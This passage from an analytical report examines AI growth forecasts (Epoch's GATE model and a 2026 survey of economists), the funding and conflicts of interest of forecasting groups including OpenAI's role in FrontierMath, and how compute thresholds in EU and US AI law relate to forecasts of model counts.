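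The model's default settings fit the economy badly. They give world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely and the hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found astonishing. 2027 is less than a month away, and banks' growth forecasts are nowhere close to that figure. The model also puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion over several years.

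Potlogea and Ho take this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, attributes some of the model's unrealistic results to the assumption that software can replace people at every task, including those that would need robots. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and competition between companies. It omits technological progress outside AI as well, but including that would make growth even faster.

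Epoch AI chose GATE's inputs from published evidence and expert opinion but has not adjusted the model to match the economy's recent history, and in January 2026 it still listed this calibration as future work. GATE is also harder to check because it does not produce wages, prices or interest rates, which economists could compare with market data. Epoch advises against reading its results as precise predictions. Economist Ben Golub's *GATE review*, written for Epoch, praises the model as a rich framework for analysis, which is a fair description of what it offers so far. GATE shows that fairly standard economics leads to very fast growth if AI can replace most labor, but it does not show that AI will replace that labor.

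### What economists and AI experts expect

In a 2026 working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger and colleagues separate opinions about AI from opinions about the economy. They put the same questions to several groups, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's other panels. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents completed the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, taking about eight hours on average.

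The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom a small minority took part. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting their answers by experience and region changed the main results little.

Participants first gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. Participants then forecast the economy both overall and assuming each scenario. The table gives median forecasts of annual US GDP growth.

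| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast is slightly higher than most professional ones. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine others for 2025–2029. Eight, including those from Goldman Sachs and the consultancy Deloitte, were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Only the White House budget office's forecast was higher, at 2.8%.

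Even assuming rapid AI progress, no group's median came near GATE's numbers. The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. They also cited an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The researchers suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

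Economists expected rapid AI progress to have a large effect on work. About 62% of American adults had a job or were looking for one in early 2026. The median economist expected that share to fall by 2050 to 55.0% with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow progress. Among about 270 million adults, the 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million fewer people working or looking for work.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

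Tom Cunningham, an economist quoted in the study, had argued that forecasters mainly disagree about how capable AI will become, and agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts into four parts. For GDP growth up to 2030, the shares were:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
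| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. 98% of the disagreement between economists (16.1 parts in 16.4) is about how AI will affect the economy. The pattern is similar for employment and inequality.

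Some of that 98% may actually be disagreement about AI, since two economists can both assume the rapid scenario but differ on how good its robots are. The researchers think this effect is small, because participants who departed from the scenario's description mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in thinking tasks than in robotics.

The result also depends on who answered. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one point to growth, as the median economist expects, that difference in probability changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. If it added 20 points, as it could in GATE, the same difference would change expected growth by 2.7 points. The probability people assign to rapid progress therefore makes little difference to their growth forecasts if they expect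 even very capable AI to have a modest effect, but it could make a large difference if they accept a model like Epoch's.

### Incentives and track records

Banks help technology companies raise money and trade their shares, so they can profit from enthusiasm about AI. According to the disclosures in Goldman's 2023 report, the bank pays its analysts partly based on its profits, including those from investment banking, but bars them from owning shares in companies they cover. The report's economists certify that the bank's business did not influence their views. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* presents the forecast alongside an estimate of $150 billion for the generative AI software market and ways for software firms to charge more.

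Consultancies have a more direct interest because they sell advice on adopting AI. McKinsey's list of 63 uses can also serve as a list of client projects. Nonprofit forecasters have their own conflicts of interest, but they do not usually earn fees from companies that act on growth estimates.

These incentives seem to affect which numbers get attention more than the forecasts themselves. Goldman publicized a figure of 7% of global GDP, but then included only a few tenths of a point in the forecasts its clients use for planning. Neither its October 2026 warning that the boost was nearing its peak nor Slok's finding was useful as sales material.

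A record of past accuracy would help readers judge how much the incentives matter, but neither Goldman's AI forecasts nor McKinsey's 2023 report comes with one. Economic forecasters can publish such records, and the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, regularly evaluates its own forecasts in public. The largest AI estimates are harder to score because they describe what could happen after widespread adoption but give no date. The 2026 study's questions have dates and rules for resolving them, so its forecasts for 2030 will be among the first in this field that anyone can properly check.

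## Who pays for AI forecasting, and conflicts of interest

Banks can pay for AI forecasts with income from their other business. The nonprofit forecasting groups depend on donors and paying clients, and some clients are AI companies whose models the groups evaluate. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which also uses the groups' numbers to plan its grants.

### Grants to the forecasting groups

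Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. The figures for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) come from its funder's announcements, including Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* gives the date of the 2022 grants. Grants made before late 2025 appear under the funder's old name, Open Philanthropy.

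| Recipient | Funder | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
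| Epoch AI | Open Philanthropy | April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Data center tracker |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | May and October 2026 | $646,000 | General support |
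| Epoch AI | Six other donors | 2023–2025 | $1,565,000 | General support and single projects |
| FRI | Open Philanthropy | December 2022 | $6,305,675 | Research on forecasting, over three years |
| FRI | Open Philanthropy | February 2025 | $10,080,000 | General support, over three years |
| FRI | Open Philanthropy | Before late 2025 | $1,071,000 | Panel of AI experts, over two years |
| FRI | Open Philanthropy | Before late 2025 | $358,850 | Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities |
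| FRI | Open Philanthropy | Before late 2025 | $100,000 | Benchmark for AI forecasters |
| FRI | Open Philanthropy | Before late 2025 | $285,000 | Two projects and a prize |

Coefficient Giving's nine grants to Epoch total $47.8 million, or 95.6% of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch has disclosed amounts. The October 2026 grant alone makes up 45% of that money, but without it Coefficient Giving's share would still be 92%.

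This calculation leaves out clients' fees and a donation from Schmidt Sciences, because Epoch AI doesn't give those sums. The fees are probably relatively small. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and the donations it lists for that year come to nearly $10 million. If the $10.3 million includes all of those donations, at most $0.4 million is left for Schmidt Sciences, small donors, and 13 commissioned projects and consultations. That is so little that Epoch may have counted some of the money in a different year. But even if clients had paid $5 million since Epoch's founding, Coefficient Giving's share would still be 87%.

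Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, so the October grant would last about four and a half years at that rate. No other listed donor has recently given enough to replace that grant.

Open Philanthropy has given FRI $18.2 million in grants. It also funded planning work by Tetlock in October 2021, about a year before FRI began.

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor". It doesn't disclose the sums or name the donor, so readers can't check whether the donor has a financial stake in AI.

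### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving had a separate Forecasting Fund until March 30, 2026. Coefficient Giving says the fund supported forecasting platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to get forecasts used in high-stakes decisions.

In its *Request for Proposals*, a Coefficient Giving fund offered $8 million to $10 million for AI systems that make forecasts or help people reason, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Applications closed on February 6. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down and would probably support fewer of these projects than planned. It gave no reason in the notice.

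Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Its grants to Epoch support this claim, since more than $23 million came after the forecasting fund closed. Makers of general forecasting tools have more to lose from the closure than Epoch does, because they presumably now compete for grants with AI projects of every kind instead of applying to a team that specialized in forecasting.

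### OpenAI and FrontierMath

An AI company that pays for a benchmark has an interest in how its own models score. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch keeps almost all of the benchmark's problems unpublished so that developers can't train models on the answers.

The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned all 300 and had access to most of the solutions, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role.

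| Date | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch announced FrontierMath without mentioning OpenAI. It had asked for permission to do so but didn't yet have it. |
| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. |
| January 2025 | A contractor complained in public. Epoch admitted that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, then explained who owned them. |

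The contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who would have access to them. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according to The Decoder, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied under the post, "We own this error." He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it. It later confirmed that the contract had allowed it to tell all of them this, so it can't blame OpenAI for its own failure to tell the others.

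Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Many readers of the original post found this promise inadequate, and Fortune (2025) covered the dispute. One contributing mathematician asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept its promise. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental models on them and keeping whichever design changes raise the score, while competitors have to wait for Epoch to test their finished models. OpenAI staff have denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

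The remaining protection was a holdout set of problems withheld from OpenAI so that Epoch could check the company's scores. Besiroglu's first reply gave the impression that this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that the team was still developing it. Under the final terms, OpenAI would receive the statements of these 50 problems without the solutions. The economist Paul Romer had wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, and in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* he accused Epoch of going through the motions.

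Romer's objection has some merit. Each problem takes an expert hours or days, so a company with the problem statements could pay mathematicians to solve all 50. The holdout set protects against solutions leaking into training by accident, but not against a developer determined to cheat. Epoch was stricter with Tier 4, the hardest set, which OpenAI also commissioned, and withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems.

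Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start, and to disclose such arrangements publicly without being asked. It now puts a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access beside the scores. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice, so its readers can also learn of the conflict.

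Epoch also changed the terms for its next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that no mathematician has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns it. Developers can buy access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* says that every buyer gets the same access. These terms remove the exclusive advantage, and there are no known solutions to leak. But OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026, so Epoch was still earning money from a company whose models it tests.

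### Google DeepMind, investors and Epoch's own shares

Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, which concluded that growth could probably continue. A company raising money for data centers would welcome that conclusion. DeepMind also commissioned the paper by Ho and colleagues that led to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and DeepMind researchers collaborated on the paper. Google therefore helped pay for the method Epoch now uses to rank Google's models against its competitors'. DeepMind and xAI have also paid Epoch to evaluate their models' mathematical abilities.

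Epoch AI's clients also include investors, such as Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater. Epoch's *Work with our experts* offers retainer clients answers within 24 hours and forecasts of the AI market. Epoch's mission is to inform the public, but an investor can profit from a good estimate that others don't have. Epoch prioritizes work it can publish but makes exceptions, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive subjects.

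Epoch also keeps part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio, because it expects them to gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for an organization that expects to need more money if AI grows quickly. But it also means that Epoch gains when markets become more optimistic about AI, a subject on which it publishes influential data.

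Epoch discloses neither the names nor the value of its holdings. If they were worth $5 million, a report that raised their price by 1% would earn Epoch $50,000, or 1% of what it spent in 2025. Few of its reports could move the share price of a company as large as Nvidia by 1%, so Epoch has little financial incentive to slant any single report. A general preference for optimistic assumptions across its reports would be harder to notice than a slant in one of them.

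### The board and the founders of Mechanize

Davidson and Cotra, both former Open Philanthropy researchers, hold two of the four seats on Epoch's board. Davidson was already advising Epoch in 2022, while still employed by the funder. Both have since left, so their remaining ties to the funder are their background there and the people they know. Cotra has a more current conflict through METR, which has paid Epoch to build a software engineering benchmark.

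The other two members, Sevilla and María de la Lama, run Epoch. Epoch AI's *María de la Lama* lists her as chief operating officer. The two outside members couldn't outvote management if they disagreed with it about a client or a contract.

Staff can also have interests that their employer doesn't know about yet. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Besiroglu was leaving Epoch to lead Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch researcher Ege Erdil and former Epoch researcher Matthew Barnett were also founders. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to help AI learn to do people's jobs. On its website, it equated its potential market with the world's total wages, which it put at $60 trillion a year.

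Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the move as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to the development of more capable AI. The investors include Friedman, who funded the FrontierMath pilot, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist (Tech Edition, 2025).

Epoch had released GATE only a month before the announcement, and GATE's results support spending heavily to reach full automation sooner, which is also a reason to invest in Mechanize. The critics produced no evidence that anyone had adjusted Epoch's research to help the company, and the founders had long been open about their enthusiasm for automation and their doubts about AI risk. Even so, a researcher who hopes to found or join an AI company has a career incentive to choose topics that the company could use and to avoid offending its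 likely investors.

### What the safeguards cover

Epoch's main safeguard is disclosure. Its funding page lists clients and describes the work, so readers can discount a result accordingly. But the page doesn't list fees, and Epoch may omit engagements under $30,000, so readers can't tell which clients matter most to its budget. Disclosure also has to come early enough for contributors to refuse, and the FrontierMath mathematicians learned of OpenAI's role only after they had written their problems.

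Before accepting work, Epoch AI asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". This independence should stop a client from rewriting or suppressing an unwelcome finding. The client can still choose the question, and the protection doesn't apply to private advice. OpenAI kept its role secret without needing to influence what Epoch wrote about the scores.

Because Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, a donor can't pay it to campaign. Its findings can still help one side of a policy debate. For example, Epoch says it might point out that a rule based on training compute needs a higher threshold to keep its scope limited. A company that wanted a higher threshold could quote this to legislators.

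Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidize its clients. Its published rules include nothing about staff who plan to start a company or take a job with a client.

Epoch AI defends its work with AI companies by saying that people making important decisions about AI tell it which questions matter, and that it learns from them. OpenAI contributed technical expertise to FrontierMath as well as money. Working with AI companies can also bring early access to models. In 2025, Epoch was unsure whether to test unreleased models because confidentiality agreements might stop it from publishing what it learned. It has since tested GPT-5.4 before release and published the results.

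The defense is weaker for the data that Epoch's forecasts need most. OpenAI has been a client since 2024, yet Epoch still has to infer OpenAI's stock of chips and GPT-4's training compute from indirect evidence. The contracts have so far given Epoch money, feedback and early access to models, but few public numbers about how the companies build them.

### Whether the money has biased the results

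FrontierMath allows a direct test. If OpenAI's models had benefited from its access to solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the ones held out. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports both scores for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problem set | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

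The first row is consistent with a benefit from access, while the second points strongly the other way, but neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over several runs, including five of the 20 held out. These results show no sign that OpenAI trained its models on the solutions.

But the test has too few held-out problems to be sensitive. The 95% interval for the gap in Tiers 1–3 runs from about −4 to 25 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a large advantage. OpenAI has the statements of all the problems in Tiers 1–3, including the held-out ones, so the comparison can't detect a benefit from those statements. The held-out problems may also be harder or easier than the rest. Epoch could allow for this by checking whether models from Google and Anthropic, which have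 no access, show the same gap.

Many of the problems were also faulty when Epoch made these comparisons. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review with AI tools had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, it reported corrections to 42% in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, presumably this one. If the errors were more common in one group of problems, they could have created or hidden a gap.

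Epoch has also published results less favorable to OpenAI, its client, than OpenAI's own. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of FrontierMath, but Epoch's own test gave 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that the score Epoch published for the full o3 model in April 2025 was also lower than OpenAI's. Business Ghana explained that OpenAI had probably tested a version with more computing power than the one it released. OpenAI continued to hire Epoch afterward.

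The other cases show no clear sign of bias either. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind paid for, was too cautious about software. An Anthropic model currently ranks first in the index that grew out of DeepMind's other commission. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that he had become more skeptical of AI risk, a central concern of Coefficient Giving's AI grants. The following year, Epoch received its largest grant from that funder. FRI's superforecasters gave human extinction from AI a much lower probability than many of the funder's staff would have, and Open Philanthropy awarded the study a prize.

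Funders could still influence which subjects the groups study. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Schmidt Sciences have all paid Epoch for work on mathematics, where computers can check answers and models have improved especially fast. Girish Sastry's $100,000 donation for robotics research is one of the few listed for a field where progress may be slower. Epoch's finding that AI progress has accelerated is based largely on mathematics and programming benchmarks. If clients mostly pay for tests of what AI is learning quickly, Epoch could score every model fairly and still overestimate how fast AI is improving in general.

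## How governments and funders use the forecasts

Donors and clients pay for AI forecasts mainly in the hope of making better decisions. It is hard to tell whether they succeed, because people use the word "influence" for several different things:

- Citation: an official report mentions a forecast, but might have reached the same conclusion without it.
- Supplying a number: a rule or plan needs a figure, such as how many models a regulator will have to supervise, and a forecasting group provides it.
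- Changing a decision: a government or funder does something it would not otherwise have done.

It is hard to show that a forecast changed a decision, because that requires evidence of what the decision-maker would have done without it. It is much easier to look up a citation or, in most cases, trace a number to its source.

### Compute thresholds in law

Compute thresholds are the part of AI law closest to what forecasters measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, but they learn what the model can do only after training. A high threshold also exempts small developers, who can't afford such large training runs.

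| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines of July 2025 | 10²³ FLOP | Treatment as a general-purpose model, if it can generate language, images or video | In use |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety and transparency duties | In force |

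PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the lowest of these thresholds, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives California's. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model as capable or influential as those above it.

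### Whether Epoch's data set the thresholds

The official documents don't support the claim, sometimes made in secondary accounts, that these thresholds were set using Epoch AI's data. Neither the EU AI Act nor the US order gives a source for its number. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act cite Epoch only for the estimate that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. The cited work dates from 2024, after EU negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023.

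In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote only that the EU threshold was "likely established" to capture the most advanced models of the time. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, is one of the study's four authors and would probably have known if Epoch had supplied the number. The threshold's drafters may still have looked at Epoch's public data.

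Epoch's influence on how the EU applies the threshold is better documented. Erben and colleagues described the two main methods Epoch uses to calculate training compute, and proposed that developers report both results. Their study came from a pool of 15 outside experts, and the European Commission (2025) stated that the pool's work informed its guidelines for developers. This is good evidence that Epoch's director helped supply technical material for a rule, although the Commission didn't specify in its statement which parts of the guidelines came from which expert.

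Erben and colleagues' main recommendation, to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, has not yet changed the law. They argued that the current threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

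### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

A regulator needs to know how many models it will have to supervise. In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. He reasoned that very few US companies had spent $100 million on one training run, while many companies, some of them European, had spent more than $10 million.

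Two detailed forecasts followed in spring 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total supply of compute. They assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. A major unknown was what share of a year's training compute the largest run would take. If it takes half, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty can.

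For *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run from spending, chip performance and training time. It then projected the number of notable models released each year and drew each model's size from the historical pattern. The first version implied unreasonably high electricity demand in 2030, so Epoch lowered the assumed cost of that year's largest computing cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

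| Threshold | Date | Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | Epoch AI (conservative to aggressive scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2026 | | 10 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | | 30 (10 to 80) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2028 | | 80 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

Epoch expected about 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP roughly a year earlier than Kumar and Manning did. Both use Epoch's database of notable models, so a gap in the database would affect both. Both forecasts also count models differently from the law. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, but might regulate companies that modify someone else's model.

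### The count in 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 would be a third, but it is missing from the list, although Epoch AI elsewhere calls it the largest known training run. Epoch AI's median forecast for the start of 2027 was about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

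The gap doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the list is out of date. It contains no model released after mid-2025 and still lists Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as in training. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate of training compute. Several of these are reasoning models, for which Epoch does not try to infer compute from benchmark scores.

The true count is probably well above three. Epoch's figures for the H100 chip imply that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about two million H100-equivalents for one day, assuming 30% utilization. OpenAI had about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, so a tenth of them could finish such a run in 11 days.

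Developers also appear to have trained fewer very large models than the trend implied. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found cheaper ways to improve its models and was short of chips. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP was likely until 2027. An earlier forecast also overestimated growth. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* projected that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if growth continued at fourfold a year, but the first to do so in Epoch's data, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

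Regulators may soon know more than forecasters about which models exceed compute thresholds. Developers must notify the European Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A complete list would let outsiders check forecasts for the EU threshold, but they could check forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP only if the list also gave each model's compute.

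### Which way to move the threshold

Even with better counts, the EU would have to decide whether its threshold should cover only models near the frontier or all models above a fixed level of capability. Suppose 10²⁵ FLOP was the right threshold in December 2023. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to cover only models near the frontier would now be about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, so a threshold tied to capability would now be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

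Erben and colleagues favor following the frontier, and suggest targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with reviews twice a year. This makes sense if the regulator can examine only a few models closely. But the regulator would also stop supervising models that were thought dangerous a few years earlier, which is safe only if society has learned to cope with them.

*Training Compute Thresholds* proposes raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, but at fivefold annual growth this would offset only 17 months of progress. The paper also forecasts that 25 to 2,007 models would exceed the current threshold between August 2025 and August 2026, a range too wide for any agency to plan its staffing around.

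A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would adjust automatically, but the current Act has no automatic formula for updates. Kumar and Manning estimated that such a threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, close to the number Erben and colleagues want. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, even if it took place outside its jurisdiction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the compute that developers declare.

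Epoch's methods could help regulators check how much compute developers declare. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large computing clusters and investigate models that score unusually well on benchmarks for their declared compute. This could expose gross underreporting, but not small violations. When Epoch tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, too imprecise to tell a model just below a threshold from one just above it.

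The laws also leave out compute that developers use after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training, but only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each problem. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be below the EU threshold, so even an accurate forecast of how many models will exceed the threshold could miss some equally capable ones.

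### Use by official bodies

Epoch lists its official users in its impact report for 2025. The best public list for FRI is in a reply by its chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), an essay by the forecaster Marcus Abramovitch. The table shows the strongest kind of influence that these accounts and the EU documents support.

| Official user | What it used or received | Influence shown |
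|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Epoch's work, in an October 2025 note on AI competition among advanced economies | Citation |
| International Energy Agency | Epoch's work, in its April 2025 report *Energy and AI* | Citation |
| International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries | FRI's research | Citation |
| US Congress | Epoch's briefings for members and staff | Contact only |
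| UK government | Paid consultation for the AI Security Institute, data analysis for a research agency, briefings | Supplying numbers |
| EU AI Office and Joint Research Centre | Paid consultation, study of compute thresholds | Supplying numbers and methods |

Both lists come from groups that rely on donations. Epoch AI used the same report to ask for $3 million, so it had a strong incentive to include its best examples. None of those examples is a government decision that changed because of Epoch's work.

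Officials who pay for a forecast or spend time on it give better evidence that they wanted the work than officials who only cite it. An official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave Epoch "support and input" throughout its forecast of model counts. This suggests that the department had a use for the answer, but it doesn't show what the department did with it.

Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a think tank, told Epoch that a report on Germany's computing strategy had relied heavily on Epoch's data on computing clusters and had informed conversations with senior policymakers. His account does not show whether the data affected German policy.

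### Effects on grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has long based its AI strategy partly on timelines, but even a large change in a timeline can leave a particular grant decision unchanged. Suppose a doctoral program does 3 units of good if transformative AI arrives after 2036 and none if it arrives earlier, while quick policy work does 1 unit either way. The program is the better grant as long as the chance of a late arrival is above one third. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra lowered her estimate of that chance from 85% to 65%, which would still favor the program. If the program did only 1.4 units of good, the cutoff would be 71%, and the same update would make policy work the better grant.

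Coefficient Giving has not published comparisons like this for its real grants. Luke Muehlhauser has said that its analysis uses Epoch's figures, but without such comparisons, his statement does not show that the figures changed who received any grant.

FRI has a better-documented case. Participants in its 2022 tournament forecast that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and they did not consider progress on those benchmarks important to their disagreement about AI's effects. Rosenberg says these results partly inspired Open Philanthropy's call for proposals for better benchmarks, and that FRI was told the tournament had played a role. Open Philanthropy cites the tournament in its public write-up, so outsiders can confirm part of this account. They can't tell whether the funder would have issued the call anyway, since many researchers already knew that benchmarks were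 quickly becoming too easy for AI systems.

In an example from outside AI, a reader who responded to Abramovitch said Open Philanthropy's forecasts about cultured meat had plausibly moved millions of dollars to better uses, such as campaigns against cages for hens. Another reader doubted that the forecasts had pushed opinion in the right direction.

### The dispute between Abramovitch and Rosenberg

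Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, had far broader doubts. In an essay published after Coefficient Giving had closed its Forecasting Fund, Abramovitch argued that philanthropists linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. Abramovitch contrasted this with other causes, which had gotten hens out of cages, saved lives from malaria, and passed or nearly passed AI laws. Abramovitch thought forecasting kept getting funded because effective altruists enjoy it, and that its supporters had started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it.

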